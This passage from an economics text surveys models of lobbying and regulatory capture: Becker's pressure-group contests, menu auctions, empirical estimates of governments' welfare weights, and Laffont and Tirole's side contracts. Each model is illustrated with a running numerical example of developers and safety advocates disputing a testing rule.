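Becker also gave a reason, separate from Olson's, why successful groups tend to be small compared with the groups that pay for them. Raising $1 million from 1,000 people takes $1,000 from each, while raising it from a million people takes $1 from each. If the waste from a tax grows with the square of what each person pays, a standard approximation, the second tax wastes a thousandth as much as the first. A very large group of payers therefore puts up little resistance, even if it is perfectly organised. Becker pointed out that governments tend to subsidise farmers in rich countries, where there are few of them, and to tax them in poor countries, where there are many. Olson would have explained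 this by saying that a few farmers organise more easily than millions.

### Whether competition favours efficient policies

Becker concluded that governments are more likely to adopt policies that raise total welfare than policies that lower it. When a policy's gains exceed its losses, the people who gain have more reason to fight for it than the losers have to fight against it. He also argued that if two policies give a group the same benefit, the less wasteful one is easier to win because the people paying for it resist it less.

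The testing-rule example partly bears this out. Suppose the advocates can campaign for either rule, while the developers can only defend having no rule. If a tenth of the residents' stake is organised, the light rule passes 23 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the strict one. After campaign costs, the advocates gain about $320,000 on average by asking for the light rule and about $166,000 by asking for the strict one, so their weakness gives them a reason to choose the rule that is also best for total welfare. If all the residents' stake is organised, they gain $39 million on average from campaigning for the strict rule and $34 million from the light one, so they choose the strict rule although it is worse for total welfare. The developers could avoid this by proposing the light rule themselves.

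The claim also depends on the losers being organised. The strict rule is worth $30 million more to society than no rule, yet it fails 88 per cent of the time in the first row of the table. Harmful changes can succeed just as easily. Suppose the light rule is already law and the developers campaign for a repeal that would save them $20 million and cost the residents $60 million. If only a tenth of the residents' loss is organised, the repeal succeeds 77 per cent of the time. The contest favours the side with more organised money at stake, so its outcome matches total welfare only if both sides are about equally organised.

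Olson's logic also implies that small groups can block useful rules. Kahn (1990), in *The Politics of Unregulation*, thought many of his fellow lawyers and economists had overlooked this. They proposed reforms that would make it harder to regulate, such as having Congress write all but the most detailed rules. Kahn objected that such reforms would make useful rules easier to block, and mentioned textile interests that had helped weaken standards for flammable fabrics.

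People must also be able to see what a policy costs them. The oil quota in Stigler's example raised prices at the pump, but drivers could not tell how much of the price was due to the quota. A cash payment to refiners would have appeared in the federal budget. Suppose people notice all of a $1 tax but only a fifth of a $1.50 price increase. They will resist the increase as if it cost them 30 cents, so an industry that wants less opposition will prefer the increase, even though it does more damage.

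Some groups prefer wasteful methods of redistribution even when everyone can see the cost. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Inefficient Redistribution* (2001) that this happens when a group's influence depends on its size. A farmer who received cash could leave farming, and the farm lobby would shrink. Price supports reward people for staying, and even attract new farmers, so the lobby keeps the numbers it needs to win the next subsidy. This is nearly the opposite of Stigler's argument, in which refiners chose the quota to keep newcomers out. Becker had raised this possibility in 1985, and *Inefficient Redistribution* quotes his remark that a satisfactory analysis has to consider "whether the influence function itself depends on the methods used".

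The cost of the contest itself may be the most serious problem. Tullock and other economists who study rent-seeking argue that the time and money people spend trying to win a transfer are a loss to society, on top of any waste in the policy. In the first row of the table, the two sides spend $10.6 million between them. The chance that the strict rule passes is worth only $3.5 million to society, so society would be better off without the contest. In this example, better representation of the residents improves policy on average but increases the net loss to society. When all of their stake is organised, the strict rule becomes the likelier result and its expected value rises to $17.1 million, but the two sides spend $51.4 million.

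Becker accepted that this spending is a cost. He suggested that groups might use some laws, such as limits on campaign contributions, to agree to waste less. Not all of the $51.4 million would be a loss, because a campaign contribution only transfers money from a donor to a politician, and a lobbyist who brings good evidence may improve the rule. But the working hours that the two sides use to cancel out each other's efforts would be lost.

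### A tug of war

McMurray (2025), in *The Invisible Hand of Politics*, applied Becker's approach to any policy that can be stricter or looser, and explicitly included the cost of the fight. Each citizen can pull the policy toward the one they prefer, as in a tug of war, and the pulls add up. A citizen's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the actual policy and the preferred one, and the cost of effort grows with the square of the effort. Each citizen therefore pulls with a force equal to that distance.

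Suppose three citizens want a rule with a strictness of 0, 2 and 10. If the rule is at 4, the first two pull toward a looser rule with forces of 4 and 2, and the third pulls toward a stricter one with a force of 6, so the rule stays where it is. In general the policy settles at the average of what people want, which also minimises their total dissatisfaction. With n citizens, the starting point counts for only one part in n + 1 of the result, so it hardly matters in a large population.

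A majority vote among the three would set the rule at 2, since two of them prefer that to anything stricter. The tug of war sets it at 4 because the third citizen cares more. In *Investing in Influence*, persuasive lobbying also moves policy systematically away from what the majority wants. Whether this is good depends on why the minority wins. If the third citizen found effort only a third as burdensome as the others did, because she was rich or well connected, the rule would settle at 6.4, and total dissatisfaction would be higher than at 4.

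McMurray calls the result "inefficient efficiency" because the effort is wasted. With the rule at 4, the three citizens push as hard as they can justify, but their efforts cancel out, at a total cost of 56 in the model's units. If they could trust each other to stop, they would have the same rule for free. Making political activity easier for everyone only increases the waste. If the cost of a given effort halved, everyone would push twice as hard, the rule would stay at 4 and the total cost would double. In the contest version of the testing-rule example, by contrast, making everyone's dollars twice as effective changes neither the odds nor the spending.

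McMurray gets his efficient result partly by assuming away Olson's problem. In his model, one person's effort moves the policy by the same amount whether there are three citizens or 100 million, and the first bit of effort is almost no burden, as in Esteban and Ray's model. A resident with $1.20 at stake would then make a little effort, and the combined effort of 100 million residents would easily outweigh that of three developers. His model is therefore more plausible for a dispute between departments of a firm, which he also discusses, than for a dispute between an industry and the public.

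### A government with no will of its own

Political scientists often object that these models leave out politicians. Bullock describes the government in Becker's model as a "machine" with no real will or objective. It has no elections or committees, and nobody in it wants a promotion or believes that one rule is better than another. The model also cannot explain why a proposal reaches a vote. That matters a lot in the testing-rule example, because the developers face a different contest when the light rule is on the agenda than when the strict rule is.

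Becker deliberately left voters out of his model. He thought their preferences were often not an independent force in politics, because pressure groups shaped them with information and misinformation. This argument is weaker for issues on which people have their own experience, such as the price of petrol or an accident in their town, because campaigns are less able to change their minds.

McMurray offers another reply. He adds an official who chooses the policy and dislikes pressure from anyone, and who minds one large pull from a citizen much more than several small ones. To minimize complaints, she chooses the average of what the citizens want, which is the same policy they would have reached by pulling on it themselves. Leaving institutions out of the model could then make no difference to the result. But this works because the official has no preference about the policy and minds every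 complainant equally. If she hoped to work for one of the developers, or had promised her voters a strict rule, she would choose a different policy.

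## Groups that bid for a policy: menu auctions

In a menu auction, unlike in Becker's model, a policymaker hears offers from every side and picks the policy that leaves her best off. The model comes from the study of competitive bidding. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) developed it in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, partly to explain how construction firms bid for government contracts, and noted that it also fits a waiter whose regular customers tip for good service, a secretary who works for several professors, and an official who hands out licences. Economists call such situations common agency, because several parties with different wishes try to influence one agent.

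### How the auction works

Each group names a contribution schedule, which states what it will give the policymaker for each possible policy. A developer in the testing-rule example might offer $5 million for no rule, $1 million for the light rule and nothing for the strict one. The groups make their offers at the same time, and no offer can be less than zero. The policymaker adds up the offers for each policy, takes her own preferences into account, and chooses. Each group then pays only what it promised for the chosen policy. Bernheim and Whinston assumed that the groups know each other's preferences, although the policymaker need not know them.

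The offers are in equilibrium when no group could do better by changing its schedule while the others keep theirs. Bernheim and Whinston showed that the policymaker must then choose the policy that leaves her best off, given the offers, and that no group can gain by offering her just enough to choose a different policy. For each group, there must also be a policy that would leave her just as well off as the chosen one and for which that group offers nothing. Otherwise the group could reduce its offers without changing the outcome.

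These conditions do not guarantee a good result. Bernheim and Whinston gave the example of a seller who can divide an object into two pieces.

| | Value to bidder A | Value to bidder B |
|---|---|---|
| Piece 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Piece 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Both pieces | 8 | 7 |

The pieces are worth most, 12 in total, if A gets piece 1 and B gets piece 2. But suppose each bidder offers 7 for the whole object and nothing for either piece. The seller sells everything to A, who gains 1, while B gains nothing. A can't do better by bidding for piece 1 alone. B has offered nothing for piece 2, so A would have to pay 7 for something worth 6. B has the same problem with piece 2, so neither bids for a single piece as long as the other doesn't, and 4 of the possible value is lost.

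In another equilibrium, A pays 1 for piece 1 and B pays 2 for piece 2. A gains 5 and B gains 4, but the seller collects 3 instead of 7, so she has no reason to help them find this equilibrium.

### Truthful strategies

Bernheim and Whinston thought the second equilibrium more likely because both bidders use truthful strategies. A bidder using a truthful strategy chooses how much gain to keep and offers the rest of what each policy is worth to it, so the difference between its offers for two policies equals the difference in their value to it. In the example A keeps 5, so it offers 1 for piece 1 and 3 for both pieces. It offers nothing for piece 2, which is worth 5 to it. The name has little to do with honesty, since a bidder can choose to keep a large gain or a small one.

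It is easy to see why truthful strategies lead to the policy with the highest joint payoff. Write v(s) for what policy s is worth to a group, n for the gain the group keeps, and u(s) for what the policy is worth to the policymaker herself. A truthful group offers v(s) − n, so the policymaker receives in total

u(s) + sum of all v(s) − sum of all n

The last term is the same whichever policy she chooses, so the policy that is best for her is also best for her and the bidders together. This holds even though offers cannot be negative. When a group dislikes a policy so much that the formula gives a negative number, it offers zero instead, which makes that policy slightly more attractive to the policymaker than the formula would. If she still rejects it, it cannot be the best policy for her and the bidders together.

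Bernheim and Whinston gave two reasons to expect groups to behave this way. Whatever the others offer, a group always has a truthful strategy that does at least as well as any other. Truthful equilibria also remain stable when the groups can talk beforehand but cannot sign a contract. If A and B planned to bid on the whole object, they could meet before the auction and agree to bid on the pieces instead, and neither would have a reason to break the agreement.

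The joint payoff includes only the payoffs of the policymaker and the people who bid. Residents without a lobby affect it only if the policymaker cares about them.

### A regulator who also weighs public welfare

Grossman and Helpman's *Protection For Sale* (working paper 1992, journal article 1994) adds concern for public welfare to the auction. Industries bid for tariffs, and politicians care about both the contributions they collect and the welfare of voters, including voters who have no lobby. The welfare weight is how much a policymaker values a dollar of total public welfare relative to a dollar of contributions.

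In the testing-rule example, suppose a regulator's welfare weight is 0.4. If nobody offers her anything, the light rule is worth 16 to her (0.4 times the total welfare of 40), the strict rule is worth 12, and having no rule is worth 0, so she adopts the light rule. The table shows what happens when groups bid, with money in millions of dollars.

| Who bids | Policy chosen | Developers pay | Advocates pay |
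|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Light rule | 0 | 0 |
| Developers only | No rule | 16 | 0 |
| Advocates only, for all residents | Strict rule | 0 | 4 |
| Both, fully organised | Light rule | 56 | 4 |

If the developers bid alone, they have to make up the 16 that the regulator loses by giving up the light rule, which is worthwhile because they save 20. If the advocates bid alone, they have to make up only 4, the difference between 16 and 12. In both cases the regulator ends up no better off than if nobody had bid, because a lone bidder pays just enough to change her mind.

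When both sides bid, they use these schedules:

| | Developers offer | Advocates offer | Worth to the regulator herself | Regulator's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 76 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Light rule | 56 | 4 | 16 | 76 |
| Strict rule | 0 | 64 | 12 | 76 |

The regulator is indifferent between the three policies, so one more dollar offered for the light rule is enough to make it choose that rule. The developers pay 56 because their presence reduces what the advocates and the regulator share by that amount, from 132 under the strict rule to 76 under the light rule. The advocates pay 4 because the developers and the regulator would together be 4 better off with no rule than with the light rule.

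Spending is therefore a poor measure of influence. The developers spend 14 times as much as the advocates, yet they get the policy the regulator would have chosen without any offers. When the developers bid alone, they spend much less and avoid the rule entirely. The advocates' entry raises the developers' spending by 40 and also makes them pay for the tests. Both sides would be better off if neither bid, but each would then have a reason to start bidding.

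The regulator gains from this conflict, since her total is 76 when both sides bid and 16 when only one does. Bernheim and Whinston found that when a group values its favourite policy more, often the only effect is that its opponents pay more. If the strict rule were worth 125 to the residents instead of 120, the light rule would still win and the advocates would still pay 4, but the developers would pay 63.

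### How many residents need a lobby

So far the advocates have represented every resident, which is very unlikely according to Olson's argument. In the next table, they represent only the organised share of the residents' stake, while the developers remain fully organised.

| Organised share of residents' stake | Policy chosen | Developers pay | Advocates pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No rule | 16 | 0 |
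| 5 per cent | No rule | 19 | 0 |
| 10 per cent | Light rule | 2 | 4 |
| 50 per cent | Light rule | 26 | 4 |
| 100 per cent | Light rule | 56 | 4 |

The light rule beats no rule once the advocates represent more than one fifteenth of the residents' stake. The developers would give up to 20 to avoid the rule, but the regulator already values it at 16, so the advocates only have to offer more than 4, which is one fifteenth of the residents' 60. If the regulator gave welfare no weight, the advocates would have to offer more than 20, so they would need to represent more than a third of the stake.

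The developers' spending changes direction twice as the advocates grow stronger, which would confuse anyone tracking the money. It rises to almost 20 as the advocates approach one fifteenth, falls nearly to zero when the light rule becomes unbeatable, and climbs again as the advocates become strong enough to threaten the strict rule. At 10 per cent the advocates outspend the developers two to one.

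In the contest described earlier, advocates with a share of a tenth won the light rule only 23 per cent of the time. Each side there spent its money in advance for a chance of winning, whereas a group in a menu auction pays only for the policy it gets, so a small advantage decides the outcome.

This result depends on truthful bidding. Suppose both sides are fully organised but neither bids on the compromise. The developers offer 90 for no rule, the advocates offer 78 for the strict rule, and both offer nothing for the light one. The strict rule wins, because 78 plus the 12 that it is worth to the regulator matches the 90. Either side could get the light rule by offering 74 for it, but that is more than either would gain from it. These offers are therefore in equilibrium, although both sides prefer the truthful outcome. The regulator collects more when neither side bids on the light rule,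 so she might encourage them not to.

Groups may also differ in how cheaply they can reward an official. If the developers could give the regulator something worth more to her than it cost them, such as a good job later, Bernheim and Whinston's analysis implies that she would act as though the developers had a larger stake. To block the light rule when the residents are fully organised, the developers would need rewards worth more to her than 3.8 times what they cost.

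### Promises, secrets and free riders

The model assumes that the regulator can rely on promises of payment. In most countries a promise to pay an official for a particular decision is a bribe, so neither side could enforce it in court. A firm that will need favours again next year may keep its word anyway. But many donors give before they know what the official will decide, and some don't get the decision they wanted.

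The rules of the bidding strongly affect the outcome. *An optimal auction perspective on lobbying* (Boylan, 1996) compares several auctions that economists have used to model lobbying. In one example, a compromise is worth 0 to each of two lobbies, while each lobby's favourite policy is worth 3 to it and costs the other 100. A menu auction produces the compromise, and the official collects 6. With the same preferences, if each lobby must make a single bid for one policy and the highest bid wins, the official collects 103 and adopts one of the harmful policies. Boylan found no agreement among economists about which auction resembles real lobbying, so the efficient result depends partly on an unproven choice of rules.

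The model also assumes that the groups know what the policymaker wants. *Menu Auctions Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Stole 2024, Toulouse School of Economics) drops this assumption. In a simple case, the developers bid alone and do not know whether the regulator's welfare weight is 0.4 or 0.1. To get no rule, they must pay 16 if the weight is 0.4 and 4 if it is 0.1. An offer of 16 always succeeds. If the two weights are equally likely, an offer of 4 succeeds half the time and costs the developers 12 on average, including their losses under the light rule when the offer fails. They therefore offer 4. Half the time, they and the regulator miss a deal that both would have preferred, though the public is better off without it.

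Martimort and Stole showed that several groups bidding in this way distort the outcome further. Each holds back its offers to avoid overpaying and ignores the effect on the others. When two opposed groups compete for legislators whose sympathies they do not know, each makes less effort to win over those who lean the other way. Policies become more polarised, competition between the groups weakens and legislators earn less. In one type of equilibrium, neither side pays anything for moderate policies, so legislators choose one of the two extremes. This resembles the failure in the example with the strict rule, but here it can persist because the groups lack information about legislators, as well as out of habit.

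The assumption that groups do not free ride holds in some equilibria but not others. Suppose the three developers bid separately and each offers $5.33 million for no rule, which adds up to the required $16 million. If one withdrew its offer, the regulator would adopt the light rule, and that developer would lose $6.67 million to save $5.33 million. Each therefore pays its share. It is also an equilibrium for all three to offer nothing, because none would pay the whole $16 million alone, but those offers would not be truthful.

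By the same reasoning, every resident would pay 4 cents for the light rule, because the rule would fail if any one of them refused. This only works if everybody knows exactly how much the regulator requires. If the price is uncertain, one resident's 4 cents hardly changes the chance of getting the rule, and Olson's problem returns. Similarly, Martimort and Stole found that producers who lobby together get higher tariffs than producers who lobby separately, although lobbying together would make no difference with full information.

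Bombardini (2008), in *Firm Heterogeneity and Lobby Participation*, let individual firms bid and added a fixed cost of taking part, such as the cost of hiring a lobbyist. In her model, an industry does best when only its largest firms contribute, because a higher tariff is worth more to them. In American data, larger firms were more likely to contribute, and industries with more uneven firm sizes got more protection. This fits Olson's observation that a few large firms often pay most of a trade association's costs.

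### When joining the auction costs money

*Campaign Finance Regulation with Competing Interest Groups* (Ujhelyi, 2008) models groups that have limited budgets and must pay to organise. The politician in the model considers public welfare only to break ties.

Suppose the developers have plenty of money and the advocates have $10 million. The developers can block any rule by offering slightly more than 10, and total welfare is zero. If the law caps each side's contributions at 8, the advocates offer 8 for the strict rule and the developers can no longer outbid them. If the developers offered 8 only for no rule, the regulator would break the tie in favour of the strict rule, which is better for the public. So the developers also offer 8 for the light rule, and the regulator adopts it. The regulator collects less than before, 8 from the developers and nothing from the advocates, but total welfare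 rises to 40. In Ujhelyi's basic model, any cap below the smaller budget leads to the efficient policy.

This changes if organising costs money. Without a cap, advocates who expect to be outbid would not set up a lobby. With a cap, a lobby would win them the light rule, so they would pay up to 60 to form one, although society gains only 40. If organising cost 50, the cap would leave society 10 worse off. Ujhelyi showed that a cap can also bring in one group and drive out another. If that replaced a strict rule with no rule, total welfare would fall from 30 to zero.

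Ujhelyi offered some evidence that caps draw in weaker groups. When Missouri introduced limits on contributions from companies and unions in the 2001–2002 election cycle, union contributions rose from 23 per cent of business contributions in 2000 to 58 per cent in 2002, mainly because business gave much less. After Congress limited federal contributions in the early 1970s, giving by political committees unconnected to a company or union rose from 16 per cent of corporate committees' giving in 1974 to 39 per cent in 1982. He called the interpretation of such examples speculative, because there was no systematic evidence on how caps affect competing lobbies.

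### Estimates of the welfare weight

Grossman and Helpman's model gives a formula for each industry's tariff, which has allowed economists to estimate how much governments care about welfare. The tariff t satisfies

t/(1 + t) = (I − L)/(w + L) × z/e

Here w is the welfare weight and L is the share of the population that belongs to some lobby. I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 otherwise, z is the ratio of domestic output to imports, and e measures how sharply imports fall when the price rises. An industry with a lobby gets a higher tariff when it has a lot of output to protect, and when the tariff drives away few imports, because the economy then loses less.

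Suppose an organised industry produces five times as much as the country imports, e is 2, and a tenth of the population belongs to lobbies. The formula then gives a tariff of 79 per cent if the welfare weight is 5, and under 5 per cent if it is 50. Low tariffs therefore imply a high welfare weight, unless a large share of the population belongs to lobbies. If everybody belonged to a lobby, the lobbies' demands would cancel out and there would be no tariffs.

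Goldberg and Maggi (1999) applied the formula to the nontariff barriers the United States had in 1983, in an article that reused Grossman and Helpman's title, *Protection for Sale*. They estimated that the government put a weight of about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, or roughly 49 to 1. An earlier draft with the same title, Goldberg and Maggi (1997), had put the ratio between 50 and 88. At 50 to 1, the developers would have to pay $2 billion to avoid a light rule that costs them $20 million. The estimates rule out a government that cares only about welfare, but not by much.

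The pattern of protection partly matched the model. Among industries without a lobby, those facing more import competition had more protection, as the formula implies. The opposite should hold among industries with a lobby, but the evidence for this was weak. Goldberg and Maggi also estimated that 84 to 88 per cent of the population belonged to a lobby, which is hard to believe, though the margin of error was wide.

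Gawande and Bandyopadhyay (2000), in *Is Protection for Sale?*, also tested the model on American data. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2005) wrote in *Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy* that both this study and Goldberg and Maggi's found very high welfare weights, which are hard to reconcile with the amount of lobbying. They suspected that the estimates had missed lobbies working against each other. Steelmakers want tariffs on steel, for example, but carmakers do not. If the two cancel out, the tariff will be low even if the government would change its policy in return for small contributions, and an economist who overlooks the carmakers will conclude that the government puts a high weight on public welfare.

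Gawande and colleagues used data from 42 countries and accounted for industries that buy from each other. This lowered the estimated welfare weight in every country, and by more than half in 15 of them, including the United States, where it fell from 54 to 21. The estimates ranged from about 1 in Bangladesh and Pakistan to 43 in Japan and far higher in Singapore, which has almost no tariffs. Their formula always gives a lower weight once it includes the buyers, so the data determine only how much lower. Neither American estimate is precise enough to rule out, at the usual level of confidence, a government that cares only about welfare. Even a weight of 21 would put the light rule well beyond the developers' reach.

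Other economists doubt that these studies test the model. Krishna and co-authors simulated a simpler world in which organised industries get protection after a surge of imports, and the standard method still produced estimates that seemed to support Grossman and Helpman. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2010), in *A Quantile-based Test of Protection for Sale Model*, reanalysed Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's data without having to decide which industries had a lobby, and found no evidence for the model.

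Gawande, Pinto and Pinto (2025), in *Heterogeneous Districts, Interests, and Trade Policy*, explain low American tariffs differently, modeling them as a bargain between members of Congress whose districts have different industries. Using data from 2002, they estimate that Congress gave exporters about as much weight as all the owners of industries that compete with imports. Exporters want foreign governments to keep tariffs low, so they oppose tariffs at home. On this account, tariffs stayed low because one set of producers outweighed another, and rose in 2017 after manufacturing exporters had lost ground. The high welfare weights estimated with earlier models may therefore partly reflect the strength of opponents of tariffs whom those models left out.

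### Why so little money?

Economists have long wondered why interest groups spend so little compared with what governments can give them. They call this Tullock's puzzle, after Gordon Tullock. Many contributions are below the legal limits, which suggests that the limits don't explain why groups give so little.

Menu auctions help explain why contributions can be small. A group that bids alone pays only what it takes to change the policymaker's mind, which may be much less than it gains. A group that faces opposition makes its largest offers for policies that the policymaker does not choose. In the testing-rule example, the advocates would have paid 64 for the strict rule, but they paid 4 for the light one, and nobody would have seen the larger offer. Ujhelyi used the same point to explain why contributions fall short of the caps.

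But we can learn little from low spending alone about how easily a government can be bought. If the regulator's welfare weight were 0.05, the developers could block the light rule for 2, a tenth of what the rule would cost them. If the weight were 50, they could not afford to block the rule and would pay nothing. Donations would be small or zero in both cases, although the first regulator gives up a policy worth 40 to the public and the second keeps it.

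Tariff studies put the United States near the high end, which implies implausibly large contributions. With a welfare weight of 50, a policy that costs the public $1 billion a year would require contributions of $50 billion a year. Stigler estimated that the oil quota cost consumers $5 billion a year. Part of that went to the oil industry, so it was not all a loss to the public, but no industry gives politicians anything like the sums the formula implies for the rest. Either such policies had some other source of support, or governments value welfare much less in some areas than in others. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga mention studies outside trade that suggest policies can be very cheap to buy.

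Campaign contributions are also a small part of what groups spend. Boylan cites an estimate that groups spend about ten times as much on lobbying, and Ujhelyi puts the revenue of professional lobbying firms at over $2 billion in each year from 2003. Most of that money goes to lobbyists, not policymakers. Lobbyists bring officials arguments and information, which the menu auction model leaves out.

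## Regulators rewarded for hiding what they find

In a menu auction, the bidders know what each policy would do before they make their offers. Legislatures usually know much less, and they rely on agencies that have the time and expertise to investigate an industry. An agency may withhold what it learns, so a group that cannot buy a policy openly may still be able to reward the agency for hiding its findings.

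In economics, a side contract is a hidden deal in which a group rewards a regulator for what the regulator reports or conceals. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) studied such deals in organisations generally. He and Jean-Jacques Laffont applied the idea to regulation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988), which became a journal article in 1991. They did so again in chapters 11 to 16 of their book *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993).

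### What silence is worth to a firm

Laffont and Tirole's model has a monopoly firm, an agency and Congress. The firm's costs may be naturally high or low. The firm knows which, Congress does not, and the agency sometimes finds out. Congress wants to maximise total welfare and dislikes leaving the firm more money than it needs, because taxes are wasteful.

Suppose a utility has to supply 5 units. A high-cost firm starts at $10 a unit and a low-cost firm at $8. Managers can cut the cost by e dollars a unit, at a burden to themselves of e²/2. Each extra dollar cut from the unit cost saves $5 in total, and the marginal burden is e, so the best e is 5. Congress reimburses the production cost, which it can see, and pays the managers separately for their unseen effort.

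Congress can ask a high-cost firm to reach $5 a unit and pay it $12.50 for the effort. A low-cost firm could pretend to have high costs and reach $5 with an effort of only 3, a burden of $4.50. It would keep the other $8, which economists call an information rent. If the agency reports that the firm has low costs, Congress can ask it to reach $3 a unit for the same $12.50, and the rent disappears. The firm would therefore pay the agency up to $8 not to report its low costs.

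Congress cannot simply punish silence, because an agency that found nothing is silent too. It can offer a bonus for evidence. Laffont and Tirole showed that the agency will report the truth if

bonus ≥ stake/(1 + λ)

Here the stake is what the group loses if the agency reports, and 1 + λ is what the group spends to give the agency a dollar's worth of benefit. If a firm has $8 at stake and spends $1.60 per dollar of benefit, it can give the agency at most $5, so a $5 bonus for reporting is enough.

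Laffont and Tirole gave several reasons why λ is above zero. A bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, an official would rather have cash than dinners of the same value, and she may feel bad about betraying the public. They thought cash bribes were less common than the hope of a later job, which either the industry or a public-interest law firm could offer. A firm can also reward the agency by not criticising it in public.

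Since the bonus costs tax money, Congress also has a reason to make the secret less valuable. When the agency has found nothing, Congress can ask a high-cost firm for an effort of 3 instead of 5. This cuts the rent a low-cost firm can get by pretending to be high-cost from $8 to $4. But a high-cost firm then produces at $7 a unit instead of $5, which wastes $2 after allowing for the managers' lighter burden. The contract is now closer to "cost-plus", where the government pays whatever the firm spends and the firm has little reason to economise.

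The firm pays no bribes in this model, because Congress makes sure that none would succeed. The possibility of bribery still leads to worse contracts and higher prices. It also leaves the firm poorer than if everyone knew it could not bribe anyone, because the more cheaply the firm can reward officials, the more Congress cuts its rent.

### Burying a finding about the testing rule

In the testing-rule example, suppose an agency tests the developers' systems before the legislature chooses between the light rule and the strict one. The earlier figures apply to systems with no unusual danger. For those systems, moving from the light rule to the strict one costs the developers 70 (in millions of dollars, as before) and gives the residents 60, so the light rule is better. If the systems are dangerous, suppose the strict rule is worth 200 to the residents instead of 120, and nothing else changes.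 Total welfare is then 110 under the strict rule and 40 under the light rule.

The amount a group would pay to keep the agency silent depends on what the legislature does without a report. If the legislature thinks danger is unlikely, it adopts the light rule unless the agency reports a problem. Reporting danger would then cost the developers 70, so they would pay up to 70 to hide it. A reassuring finding would not change the rule, so nobody would pay to hide it.

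With these figures, the legislature should adopt the strict rule whenever the chance of danger is above one in eight, unless the agency reports that the systems are safe. The residents would then lose 60 from a reassuring finding. If safety advocates represent a tenth of the residents' stake, they could offer at most 6 to suppress it.

The cost of making secret transfers reduces both sums. The table shows the most each side could give the agency, measured by what it is worth to the agency, and therefore the bonus that would keep the agency honest.

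| What it costs to give the agency $1 of benefit | Developers, to hide danger | Advocates with a tenth organised, to hide safety | Advocates with everyone organised, to hide safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 70 | 6 | 60 |
| $1.50 | 46.7 | 4 | 40 |
| $2.00 | 35 | 3 | 30 |
| $5.00 | 14 | 1.2 | 12 |

The bonus is a transfer from taxpayers to officials, so society loses only what is wasted in raising the taxes to fund it. Laffont and Tirole put that waste at about 30 cents per dollar in the United States. At a transfer cost of $2, a bonus of 35 for reporting danger wastes 10.5, while the report raises total welfare by 70, so the legislature should pay the bonus.

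A reassuring report is worth much less, because replacing the strict rule with the light one raises total welfare by only 10. That still justifies a bonus of 3, which wastes 0.9. But if all the residents were organised and secret transfers cost $1.50 per dollar, the bonus would have to be 40 and would waste 12, which is more than the gain of 10, so the legislature would do better to keep the strict rule whatever the agency reported.

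Ignoring the agency is an extreme version of what Laffont and Tirole call reducing the stakes. Tirole considers it a central feature of bureaucracy. In *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993), he argues that governments follow rigid rules because they don't trust officials to use information that affects other people. Procurement rules, for example, may make an official choose the lowest bid even if another supplier is more reliable, because an official who could weigh reliability could also favour a friend. He adds that cost-plus contracts give firms a reason to corrupt the auditors who measure the costs.

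### Which groups gain from ignorance

In most accounts of lobbying, a group's influence depends on its stake and how well it can organise. Laffont and Tirole added a third factor, whether the group gains when the legislature is uninformed. An agency official in their model can hide evidence but cannot invent it, so a group can pay her only to keep information from the legislature. A group therefore has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, meaning regulation by a legislature that lacks information the agency could provide.

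In the testing-rule example, if the legislature adopts the light rule when the agency reports nothing, advocates gain nothing by bribing the agency, even if every resident belongs to their group. They want findings of danger reported, and the agency has no reason to hide those findings unless the developers pay it to. Likewise, the developers gain nothing by bribing the agency if the legislature adopts the strict rule when the agency reports nothing.

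Laffont and Tirole's example was a monopoly whose factory pollutes. Pollution rises with output, and the people who live nearby (the "environmentalists") neither buy the product nor pay for the regulation. If the agency proves that the firm has high costs, Congress no longer has to worry that a low-cost firm is pretending to have high costs, so it can demand more effort. This lowers the firm's cost and price, which raises output and pollution. The environmentalists would therefore like the agency to suppress the finding.

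The result reverses if output is fixed and the regulation concerns equipment that reduces pollution. Evidence about what the equipment costs lets Congress buy more of it, so the environmentalists want the agency to report everything and have no reason to make a side contract. They therefore have no power in this case, although they had power in the first case with the same stake and organisation.

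Customers who want low prices resemble the second case, because a better-informed Congress sets lower prices. Laffont and Tirole also applied the idea to welfare benefits that the rich pay for and the poor receive. Inefficient regulation keeps benefits low, so the rich gain from ignorance.

Laffont and Tirole use "power" in a narrow sense. A group has power if Congress changes the regulation because the group could collude with the agency. A consumer group without this kind of power might still win votes in Congress or persuade the public.

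### When both sides can collude

In Becker's model, pressure groups compete, and a stronger group on one side reduces the other's influence. Laffont and Tirole found that the bribery threats from two groups can instead add up, because each group wants the regulator to hide different findings.

The factory's owners want to hide evidence that its costs are low, and the environmentalists want to hide evidence that they are high, so Congress has to pay the agency a bonus for reporting either. Congress also lets the firm produce more when the agency reports nothing. This brings output closer to what the firm produces when the agency reports high costs, so the environmentalists gain less from silence. But the firm then has to work harder to keep costs down and, as in the utility example, asking for more effort leaves a low-cost firm with a larger rent. A low-cost firm therefore earns more when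 the environmentalists are better organised.

Environmentalists, in turn, benefit when the firm can bribe more cheaply. Congress then asks for less effort from a firm with unknown costs, so the price rises, output falls and the air is cleaner. Laffont and Tirole call the two groups "objective accomplices" because both gain when Congress is uninformed.

This holds only if Congress cannot do without the firm. If Congress can refuse to deal with a high-cost firm, a low-cost firm gains nothing by pretending to have high costs, and its rent disappears. Stronger environmentalists raise the cost of keeping the firm open, which makes refusal more attractive to Congress, so their strength may hurt the firm after all.

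The testing-rule example shows more simply how the two threats add up. Suppose the legislature responds to silence with a rule halfway between light and strict, which costs the developers 55 and is worth 90 to the residents if the systems are safe. Burying a finding of danger is then worth 35 to the developers, half as much as before. But burying a finding of safety is now worth 30 to the residents, or 3 to advocates who represent a tenth of them. At a transfer cost of $2, the legislature has to offer a bonus of 17.5 for a finding of danger and 1.5 for a finding of safety. The two sides never cancel each other out, because the developers would pay only if the systems were dangerous and the advocates only if they were safe.

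### A second group as a watchdog

Advocates can also make bribery harder. Laffont and Tirole found that better-organised consumers always reduce welfare in their model, but acknowledged in a footnote that this could change if consumers supplied their own information and monitored the agency.

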